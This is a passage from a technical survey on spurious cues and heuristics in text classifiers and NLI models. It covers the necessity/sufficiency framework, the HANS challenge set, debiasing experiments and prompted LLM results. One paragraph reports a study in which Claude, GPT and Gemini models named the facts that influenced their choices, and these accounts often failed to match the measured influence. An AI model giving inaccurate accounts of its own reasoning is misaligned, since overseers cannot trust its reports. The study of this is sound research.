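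The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone put the cue in:

$$\text{PS}=p\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y\;\big|\;X_i\neq x_i,\;X_{-i}=x_{-i},\;Y\neq y\big)$$

Both formulas apply to a single text, and their values can differ between texts. "The woman was happy" contradicts "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" because she is angry, so "not" is unnecessary there. A film title is normally irrelevant, but "Titanic" is necessary in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore average each probability over texts to get one value per cue.

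They define a cue's spuriousness as $1-\text{PS}$. Taken literally, this makes almost every cue in language somewhat spurious, since context can nearly always override a word. They accept this and suggest treating a cue as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high, but they don't say how high. Combining high and low values of the two probabilities gives four kinds of cue. They give "the movie is brilliant" as an example of high sufficiency; the surrounding praise and the "refund" example are this report's additions.

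| | Low sufficiency | High sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low necessity** | Irrelevant: a director's name, or "!!" at the end of a sentence | Enough alone, but replaceable: "the movie is brilliant" in a review full of other praise |
| **High necessity** | Needed, but only together with its context: "not", word overlap | Decides the label alone: the word "refund", if the task is to find messages containing that word |

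The spurious correlations that Elangovan and colleagues describe mostly belong in the top left cell, where the cue does not affect the label. Heuristics overlap with the bottom left cell, because a rule such as "'not' means contradiction" relies on one word that affects the label and ignores the other words that affect it.

The table has no cell for true language understanding, because understanding is a way of combining cues. Like Eisenstein's causal criterion, the table sorts cues, while the three-way distinction sorts models. One could try to close this gap by treating combinations as cues, since "not good" is much closer to sufficient than "not" is. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) goes some way in this direction. It favours features with a high combined probability of necessity and sufficiency, and these are elements of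 a model's internal vector that need not correspond to single words.

### An estimate for "good"

Elangovan and colleagues use the word "good" as an example of a heuristic, so it is a fair test of the scheme. Suppose the kettle firm labels each message "favourable" or "not favourable". The table shows four favourable messages that contain "good" and whether replacing "good" with another word changes each label.

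| Message | "nice" | "plain" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good kettle. | no | yes | yes |
| This kettle looks good. | no | yes | yes |
| A good kettle that boils fast. | no | no | yes |
| It came in a good box and is the best kettle I have owned. | no | no | no |
| *Estimated PN* | *0* | *0.50* | *0.75* |

The estimate ranges from 0 to 0.75 on the same four messages. In the last two, other praise can keep the message favourable, and long reviews usually contain plenty of other praise. A word can therefore get a low PN because the text is repetitive, even when a model is right to treat the word as praise.

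We can test sufficiency on four messages that are not favourable: "A bad kettle", "A noisy kettle", "The old lid leaks" and "Not a quiet kettle". Replacing the adjective with "good" makes the first two favourable but leaves the others as complaints ("The good lid leaks", "Not a good kettle"), so PS is 0.5. Adding "It came in a good box" to each message makes none of them favourable, so PS is 0. "Good" falls in the same cell as a director's name if we use "nice" to replace it and the box sentence to add it.

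Joshi and colleagues' definition averages over random words that fit the context. To approximate this, they had RoBERTa-large fill in the blank and labelled the results themselves. Using 20 random examples per cue, they estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation in NLI, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for an inserted "!!". With samples this small, the 95% margins run from about 0.58 to 0.92 for negation and from 0.48 to 0.85 for overlap, so the estimates clearly separate both cues from "!!" but not from each other. They did not publish similar estimates of PS.

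The choice of replacement also matters with recent models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and name the kinds of risky content that most influenced the rating. The researchers then replaced the passage containing the top-named risk and counted how often the rating changed. In a comparison on two Claude models, the rating changed 71% of the time when the new passage came from a different risk category, and 31% of the time when it expressed the same kind of risk in other words. Even a one-point change counted, which may explain why the milder edit changed the rating so often.

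### A cue can be necessary and sufficient and predict nothing

The definition of sufficiency can give a cue the highest possible score even when the cue alone doesn't predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky used four phrases to argue against dataset balancing: "very good" and "not bad", which are positive, and "very bad" and "not good", which are negative. Suppose "not" is the cue, "negative" is the label and "very" is the only alternative to "not". The only phrase with both the cue and the label is "not good". Replacing "not" with "very" makes it positive, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. The only phrase with neither is "very good". Replacing "very" with "not" makes it negative, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 1. Joshi and colleagues' formula therefore gives "not" a spuriousness of zero. But "not" occurs once with each label, so a model that answers "negative"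 whenever it sees "not" is right half the time.

The rule fails on "not bad", which has the cue but not the label. PN averages over texts that have both the cue and the label, and PS over texts that have neither, so neither formula directly includes the cases where a heuristic fails. Joshi and colleagues seem to use "insufficient" more loosely when they apply it to negation, to mean that the reader also needs the cue's context.

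In NLI, the formula and the looser sense agree better. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, but adding it to a neutral one usually leaves it neutral. For example, a premise that children are playing football leaves open whether they are brothers, so both "the children are brothers" and "the children are not brothers" are neutral. With equal numbers of entailed and neutral pairs, PS would be near 0.5. Judging a heuristic still requires a simpler figure, the share of texts containing the cue that have the expected label.

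### Applying the edits to a model

So far the edits have concerned the correct label, which people have to supply. Researchers can also record a model's answer, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, and compare the two. If a cue is sufficient for the model's answer but not for the correct label, the model relies on that cue too much.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies this idea to hate-speech detectors. It masks parts of a text and lets a fine-tuned language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens (words or pieces of words). If the name of a social group is sufficient for the verdict "hateful", the detector should wrongly flag neutral statements such as "I live with two [members of the group]". If the name has low necessity, the detector should often wrongly flag abuse aimed at people or things outside the protected groups, because its verdict would depend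 little on the target.

Asking the model which cues it used would take less work. Pawar and colleagues tested this with eight model configurations from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model chose a financial adviser for a client described by 18 facts, then named the three facts it said had influenced it most. In 57.6% of the answers, at least one fact the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the lowest-scoring fact it had named. That figure exaggerates the problem a little, because it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score rests on only three trials. But the models' rankings of their three facts also agreed only weakly with the measured necessity (an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement).

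### What training did to each kind of cue

If necessary and irrelevant cues differ as Joshi and colleagues describe, the usual remedies should work on only one of them. They tested this with RoBERTa-large and MNLI. For the irrelevant cue, they edited the data so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those were labeled neutral. For the necessary cues, they used the word overlap and negation already in MNLI.

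The first remedy was to balance the data by splitting the examples by cue and discarding some until the three labels were equally common within each group. Models trained on one group were then tested on the other. When the cue was "!!", accuracy hardly depended on the group. When the cue was word overlap, which no longer predicted the label in the balanced training data, a model trained on pairs where the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words still did poorly on pairs where it contained less than 20%, especially entailed ones.

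Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different abilities. Seeing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, while seeing that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" requires knowing about the climate. This explanation is convincing, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison. The researchers inserted the "!!" themselves, so the groups with and without it are alike in every other way, whereas the high-overlap and low-overlap pairs occurred naturally and differ in many ways. An irrelevant cue that occurs naturally, such as Spielberg's name in a film review, might behave like overlap, because reviews of his films may well discuss different things from reviews of other films.

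The second remedy deletes the cue from the model's representation, the 1,024 numbers RoBERTa-large produces for a sentence pair. A simple classifier called a probe learns to detect the cue from these numbers. The method removes the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, probes had largely lost the ability to detect word overlap, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailed had also dropped sharply. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. Negation fell in between. Accuracy held up much longer than it did for overlap, then dropped suddenly.

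A third experiment measured how easily a probe could find each cue after several kinds of training that weaken the cue's link with the label. The measure is compression, roughly how much the representation shortens a description of which examples contain the cue. Higher compression means the cue is easier to find.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
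| Discarding examples to balance the groups | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Training to correct a deliberately biased model (product of experts) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Giving less weight to examples a biased model gets right (debiased focal loss) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Optimising for the worst-performing group (Group-DRO) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

No method made overlap or negation harder to find. Joshi and colleagues explain that "not" can still be detected in a representation of "not good". Two of the methods made the irrelevant cue, "!!", much harder to find, one made little difference and one made it slightly easier. The contrast between the two types of cue is therefore real but depends on the method. Balancing made "!!" less prominent, but a probe still detected it with 97.7% accuracy.

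A cleaner version of the experiment used sequences of ten whole numbers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were identical, and the presence of a 2 was an irrelevant cue. In another, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, so the cue was necessary. As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the irrelevant cue became harder to find in the trained networks, but the necessary cue stayed easy to find even when the correlation was zero. So a probe that finds "not" inside a language model is no evidence of a shortcut, because a model that handles negation correctly must also represent that word.

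Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model needs more examples of the rare ways in which a necessary cue combines with other words. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) presents results on paraphrase detection that support this. "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" contain the same words but mean different things, and the training set had only 247 such pairs. When these pairs were removed, a BERT model's accuracy on a test full of similar pairs fell by 7.7 percentage points from 45.9%, compared with a fall of 1.6 points when random examples were removed instead.

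Prompted models can also pick up irrelevant cues. GPT-3 reportedly followed planted cues such as punctuation when they perfectly predicted the labels of the solved examples in its prompt. It did so less when the labels were the words "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0.

### Negation, word overlap and distance

People mostly agree on which simple words are spurious. Wang and Culotta asked two annotators to judge words that strongly predict the label in film reviews, product reviews, online comments and tweets. A word counted as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. The cues that matter most in NLI and relation extraction are harder to judge.

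Elangovan and colleagues list negation in SNLI hypotheses among the "spurious factors", alongside sentence length. But removing "not" usually changes the label, which suggests that negation is not spurious. Still, the word alone doesn't determine the label. In He's examples, the premise "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love dogs", is neutral toward "I don't love cats" and entails "I don't fear dogs".

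Part of the correlation between negation and contradiction also comes from the writers. Joshi and colleagues distinguish correlations in which the cue affects the label from those in which something else, such as a writer's habits, affects both, and note that the two often occur together. One example comes from SNLI sentences that people had edited to change the label. Among examples with a negation word, the share of contradictions was 52% before the edits and 66% after them. The word "not" had the same meaning throughout, so the rise reflects how people chose to edit. A model that always answers "contradiction" when it sees "not" is following a heuristic, and some of the accuracy it gains this way comes from how people happened to write the data.

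**Word overlap.** Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". They then change one word of the hypothesis at a time, replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked", "doctor" with "guard" or "the" with "an". Of these changes, only the last leaves the hypothesis entailed, and the others make it neutral. They conclude that word overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN).

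But these edits change two things at once. Writing "guard" for "doctor" reduces the overlap and also changes who received the money. "The performer gave the physician money" shares hardly any content with the premise and still follows from it. With replacements that preserve the meaning, the PN of overlap would be close to 0. The estimate of 0.7 may mostly reflect the fact that a randomly chosen word seldom means the same as the original. Nobody can swap a degree of overlap for another as they would swap one name for another, so the edits can't settle what overlap contributes by itself. (Testing models for reliance on overlap is no simpler, as Joshi and colleagues found when two such tests gave very different results.)

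Elangovan and colleagues describe word overlap as both a heuristic and a spurious correlation. In their discussion of replication, they say that BERT relies on "heuristics such as lexical overlap". Elsewhere, they describe the study that exposed this reliance as a report of spurious correlations. Overlap fits their definition of a heuristic better, because a sentence that repeats the words of another often follows from it, for reasons that have little to do with any particular dataset.

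**The distance between two protein names** is Elangovan and colleagues' main example of a spurious correlation, and they call it "highly unreliable". The edits support this judgment. "A phosphorylates B" and "A, an enzyme found mainly in the liver, phosphorylates B" report the same relation, so the names don't have to be close together. Closeness isn't sufficient either, because "We measured A and B" puts the names close together without relating them. Distance therefore belongs in the cell with "!!".

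A linguist could still defend the distance cue as a heuristic. Words that belong together grammatically tend to stand close together, and a writer who reports that one protein modifies another will often name both in one short clause. This gives the cue a basis in language, which "!!" lacks. But the cue has no effect on the label, because the writer's meaning influences both the relation and the distance. The top left cell therefore contains both accidents of a sample and by-products of how people normally write, which Elangovan and colleagues' definitions distinguish but the edits do not.

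They call distance spurious because they consider it unreliable. Someone could check this by counting how often close pairs are related in a random sample of abstracts.

### Four reasons for calling a cue spurious

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because researchers object to cues for the different reasons that Bell and Wang counted. In a version of their survey based on a smaller sample, they explain how they identified four of these reasons. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They kept 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 frequently cited works. Each of them coded the 65 papers separately before they agreed on a shared set of themes. They then assigned themes to papers together, so there is no measure of how much two independent readers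 would agree.

They call the results "pragmatic frames" and illustrate them with a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise a metal marker that technicians place on the patient, and the marker's position differed between hospitals. One could object that the marker is irrelevant to the disease (relevance), that the rule would fail in other hospitals (generalisability), that no doctor would diagnose this way (human-likeness) or that it could harm patients (harmfulness).

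For the X-rays, all four objections apply. For cues in language they often separate, as in this table of plausible verdicts.

| Cue | Relevant to the task? | Likely to hold in other texts? | Would a person use it? | Harmful to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name in film reviews | No | While the director's films remain popular | As a first guess | Hardly |
| "Not" as a sign of contradiction | Yes | Partly | Yes, with the rest of the sentence | Hardly |
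| Word overlap as a sign of entailment | Partly | In ordinary text, often | When skimming | Hardly |
| Distance between two proteins | Disputed | Probably, to some extent | When skimming | If false relations reach a medical database |
| Religious word in toxic comments | No | Yes, on similar sites | Some people would | Yes |

The last row shows most clearly how the frames can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that mentions of minority groups are genuinely correlated with abuse online, because those groups receive so much of it. A toxicity detector that uses this stable correlation will also penalise members of those groups for mentioning their own group.

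Each frame also has limitations. Judging relevance requires a precise description of the task. Papers that appeal to generalisability rarely specify which other texts a rule should work on, and no rule works on all possible texts. Human-likeness assumes that people perform a task in one known way, and it conflicts with the aim of building systems that outperform people. Judging harm requires choosing between describing the world as it is and as it should be. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that shows nurses as women and chief executives as men, which matches current statistics but reinforces a stereotype.

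The purpose of a system determines which frame matters most. Elangovan and colleagues built their protein model because biological databases recorded modifications such as phosphorylation for only 4% of known protein interactions, and experts were adding most of them by hand. If the experts only want to know which abstracts to read first, a model that relies on distance could save them time, and each mistake would waste a few minutes. If the model writes its findings straight into the database, its mistakes become false entries that other researchers may rely on.

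## Building tests on which the heuristic fails

A challenge set consists of texts on which a heuristic and the meaning lead to different answers. Such texts are rare in ordinary tests. To build a challenge set, researchers write down the rule they suspect the model is using, find inputs where it gives the wrong label, and keep everything else about those inputs as ordinary as possible. They should also include inputs where the rule gives the right label, because otherwise a model that always answers "no" could get full marks.

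The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis. The last two columns show how many pairs in MNLI's training set support or contradict each rule.

| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where it works | Example where it fails | Support | Contradict |
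|---|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
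| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, because a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run of words from the premise contains only words from the premise. The counts are nested in the same way. But in the test, McCoy and colleagues kept the groups separate so that, for example, no overlap item also fits the subsequence rule.

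The sentence pairs in HANS come from 30 templates filled with nouns and verbs. For each of the three heuristics, five templates produce pairs where it works and five produce pairs where it fails. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The test is less varied than its size suggests, because the 15,000 pairs on which the heuristics fail come from only 15 templates.

Templates make it easier to control other cues. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly go with any verb. This rules out hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject without looking at the premise. A model also has to know that a clause can follow "believed" to see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set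 in each construction the item requires.

A model might learn the overlap rule because it is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" → "I care"), and a model could handle those by adding a crude rule about negation. But the overlap rule applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs (0.6%), so in this strict form it could explain very little of a model's score on MNLI. A looser rule, by which more shared words make entailment more likely, could explain more.

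### How BERT and three older models did

McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older neural networks on MNLI. The models scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they got at least 93% right in each group where the heuristic works. Where it fails, no model got more than 16% right in any group, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 16% on overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents. (Ravuru and Srivastava's more recent BERT models averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3%.)

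BERT's results varied widely between constructions. The table compares its accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise with its accuracy on pairs of a similar construction where it doesn't.

| Construction, with an example where the hypothesis does not follow | Follows | Does not follow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped: The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | – | 0% | – |
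| Passive: The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Adverb: Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 100% | 8% | 54% |
| "And": The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 77% | 39% | 58% |
| "Unless" or "if": Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 100% | 50% | 75% |

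BERT did worse than usual on the pairs with "and" where the hypothesis does follow, so part of its 39% on the pairs where it doesn't follow comes from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment". Averaged over both kinds of pair, it did only slightly better than guessing.

Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% even after the researchers excluded anyone who got an easy control question wrong. Three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so the heuristics probably did not cause their errors. BERT's errors, by contrast, were almost all cases where it wrongly judged that the hypothesis followed, as the heuristics predict.

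### Heuristic or unfamiliar grammar?

Joshi and colleagues raise the main objection to treating a HANS score as a measure of how much a model relies on overlap. To get a different label while keeping the overlap complete, a test writer has to change something else in the sentences, and the model then has to understand that change too. Many HANS items require the model to interpret passives or adverbs such as "probably", and such items are rare in MNLI. A model could therefore fail because it has rarely seen these constructions.

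To test this, Joshi and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large gets almost half of the non-entailment items in HANS wrong, but only 6.4% of those in the ordinary data. The ordinary data is a much better guide to how often overlap will cause errors on text like MNLI.

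The 93.6% may overstate understanding, however, because success on the ordinary pairs could come partly from another shortcut. Their hypotheses need not consist entirely of words from the premise. A ten-word hypothesis that repeats nine words from the premise and adds "never" would qualify, and a model could label it correctly just by treating "never" as a sign of contradiction.

Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain all of BERT's errors on HANS. "The senators mentioned the artist" is a simple sentence, yet BERT got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. BERT also got every passive pair right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and every one wrong when it didn't. If passives merely confused BERT, we would expect errors on both kinds of pair. BERT probably relies on word overlap when it can't apply the grammar. In that case, both explanations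 are partly right, and the heuristic does the most harm on sentences unlike the training data.

The direction of the errors matters because a low score alone doesn't identify a heuristic. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested whether NLI models infer from roundabout wording, like that in its title, that something happened in an unusual way. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, got 0 of 188 items right because it answered "neutral" every time and no item had that label. The score shows that the model didn't draw the intended inference, but not that it followed any rule about wording. "Neutral" is also a defensible answer, since the roundabout sentence suggests something unusual without stating it.

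HANS scores can also vary a lot between training runs, as they did for Ravuru and Srivastava. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found this even among BERT models that scored similarly on the ordinary test, so a single run is weak evidence about a type of model.

### Adding the exceptions to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, none of them identical to a test item. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in every part of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%). BERT could therefore learn these distinctions, but the original MNLI training set provided little signal for learning them.

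BERT might simply have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training several times with some of them omitted. Some of what it learned carried over to the omitted templates. Its accuracy on non-entailment cases with "probably" and similar adverbs rose from 8% to 84%, even though the added data contained no such sentences. But when the researchers omitted passives whose hypothesis follows and kept those whose hypothesis doesn't, accuracy on the omitted type fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, a heuristic that would get a perfect score on a test containing only misleading passives.

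The researchers also tried comparisons from another dataset, of the form "X is not more nasty than Y" → "Y is not more nasty than X". The added training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Training data can also strengthen the heuristic. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on model-written pairs selected so that all the entailment pairs, and only those, had complete overlap. The model's accuracy on the overlap items where the heuristic fails dropped towards zero. Model-written pairs not selected this way had no consistent effect. Among those, 92% of the pairs with complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in the original MNLI data, so the cue was only slightly stronger.

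### Prompted models up to 2024

Early large language models did badly on HANS unless the prompt contained solved examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% without examples, which is about chance, and 73.2% with several.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, compared eight models on a collection they call Shortcut Suite. It contains 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic, and three altered versions of the ordinary pairs:

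- *Negation*: the hypothesis ends with an irrelevant statement such as "and green is not red".
- *Position*: a phrase such as "and red is red" occurs five times at the beginning or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- *Style*: a program has rewritten the premise in the style of the Bible.

Each model was tested with and without three solved examples, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy for two of the models. For each HANS heuristic, it includes only items on which that heuristic fails.

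| Model and prompt | Ordinary | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, examples | 83.9 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, examples and reasoning | 83.0 | 100.0 | 66.0 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 70.3 |
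| Llama 2 70B, plain question | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, examples | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, reasoning | 60.3 | 69.7 | 44.7 | 25.3 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, examples and reasoning | 70.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 38.4 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

Llama's results depended heavily on the prompt. Given three solved MNLI examples and no reasoning, it answered "entailment" to almost every HANS item, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they don't reason step by step. The overlap scores fit this conclusion when the prompt includes examples, falling from 75% to 49% to 4% for the Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But with a plain question, all three models score between 40% and 42%, so size had no clear effect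 on the overlap scores.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. It often helped, but it lowered GPT-4's score on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%. A model can also apply the heuristic within its reasoning. Given the premise that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro reasoned that "the professor recommended the bankers" restated the premise.

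GPT-4 lost 31 points when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant statement containing a negation, but it also lost 18 when the irrelevant phrases contained none. Much of the drop may therefore come from the strange additions rather than the negation. Some additions may also change the correct label. For example, a careful reader could object that the premise doesn't support "and nothing comes from nothing", which Yuan and colleagues treat as true by definition.

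### Newer results on HANS and word overlap

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, still did worse on HANS than on ordinary data. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked it whether each hypothesis followed from its premise, without giving it examples. It got 91% right on MNLI and 82% on HANS.

The 2026 results on HANS come from much weaker models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3%, and that strengthening the parts of the network that track certain grammatical dependencies raised this to 54.9%. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI correctly answered 39.2% and 45.1% of the examples on which the heuristics fail. A training method that uses written guidance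 about the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. So the heuristics still affect small models and models with little task-specific training, but we can infer little from these scores about the strongest models of 2026.

Some language models have difficulty with passives even when the verb is new. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used the made-up verb "blorked" and chose the nouns so that guessing the verb's meaning would help little. People did about equally well on active and passive test sentences, while the language models did reliably worse on the passive ones. This fits the view that models do badly on HANS partly because of unfamiliar grammar.

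Word overlap may also help models with metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven models on five sets of inference items containing metaphors, then had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on average. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a low value means high overlap.

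| Dataset | Edit distance, original → literal | Accuracy, original → literal |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 → 24 | 95.4% → 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 → 35 | 95.0% → 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 → 37 | 87.5% → 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 → 36 | 85.2% → 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 → 108 | 90.5% → 88.6% |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. In four of the datasets, accuracy falls as edit distance rises, but Meta4XNLI, which has by far the greatest distance, doesn't fit this pattern. Some of the literal versions are also faulty. In one, the rewriting changed "muse" to "model", so the premise no longer entailed that the woman was Chanel's muse. Qwen correctly classified the pair as not entailment, but its answer was scored as an error.

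These results also don't show that Qwen takes overlap as a sign of entailment. In IMPLI, the hypotheses that don't follow also repeat most of the premise. For example, "And they felt the carpet rising, rising" does not follow from "And they felt it rising, rising". A model that used the HANS heuristic would get such items wrong, but Qwen got 95% of the dataset right. Two short sentences that differ in one word may simply be easier to compare.

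Other research looks at the models' internal representations instead of their answers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, took a sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a sentence $d$ that shares many words with $a$ but means something else. They counted a representation as successful if the distances between the sentences' vectors satisfied

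$$\text{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}.$$

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the vectors for sentences with shared words were often too close together at every layer, though less so in the later ones. Models trained to represent sentence meaning were nearly perfect when the misleading sentence differed mainly in a name, but did poorly when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or who did what to whom. This is a problem for search engines that compare such vectors directly. It is weaker evidence about inference, because a model can represent two sentences similarly and still use the small difference to answer correctly.

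Word overlap also remains a cue in new data. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a three-label dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a program that guesses the label from word overlap alone gets 54.1% right on the normal set and 39.7% on a harder, filtered one.

### What a pass rules out

When a model fails a challenge set, its errors are evidence that it uses the heuristic if they go in the direction the heuristic predicts. A model that passes may still use a different heuristic. Asked a plain question, GPT-4 got 100% of the overlap items right when the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer and 96.7% when it gives the right one, so it was not following that heuristic on these sentences. It still missed about a quarter of the subsequence items on which the subsequence heuristic gives the wrong answer.

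A model can also pass the misleading half of a test because it tends to answer "no". Asked a plain question, Mistral-7B got 96.2% of those overlap items right, but only 53.9% of the items where the hypothesis does follow. This tendency can also raise a model's total score. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. With the graphs, it answered "no" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI. If all the changed answers went from "yes" to "no", roughly 1,600 of the extra "no" answers on HANS were right, but only about 350 of those on MNLI. Min and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to the graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences, not to better understanding.

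Finally, a high score on HANS means little if the model was trained on its examples, which have been public since 2019. *Lost in Inference* found almost no eight-token sequences shared between HANS and the training text of two Llama-style models, but this doesn't cover models trained on other text. Many HANS sentences are shorter than eight words, so the check could miss them if they appeared separately. A search for copied text also can't detect new sentences built from the same templates, and training on such sentences was enough to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS to about 100%.

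## Scoring matched pairs instead of single answers

Two of the kettle classifiers, the signature reader and the "good" spotter, correctly label the complaint "The lid broke in a week" as negative, but only because they don't find their cue. They also label "The lid lasted for years" as negative, which is wrong. The meaning composer changes its answer to positive. Since the two messages differ only in what happened to the lid, a classifier that gets both right has probably responded to that difference.

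These messages form a matched pair, two inputs that differ in only one controlled fact and that a tester scores together. Elangovan and colleagues propose giving a model credit for a test item only if it also answers the altered "control" correctly. They take the idea of matched pairs from clinical studies, where researchers match patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't.

### Contrast sets

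Linguists have long used minimal pairs, pairs of words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, to show that a language treats two sounds as distinct. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method for repairing test sets. An expert makes small edits to an existing test item that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets every version right.

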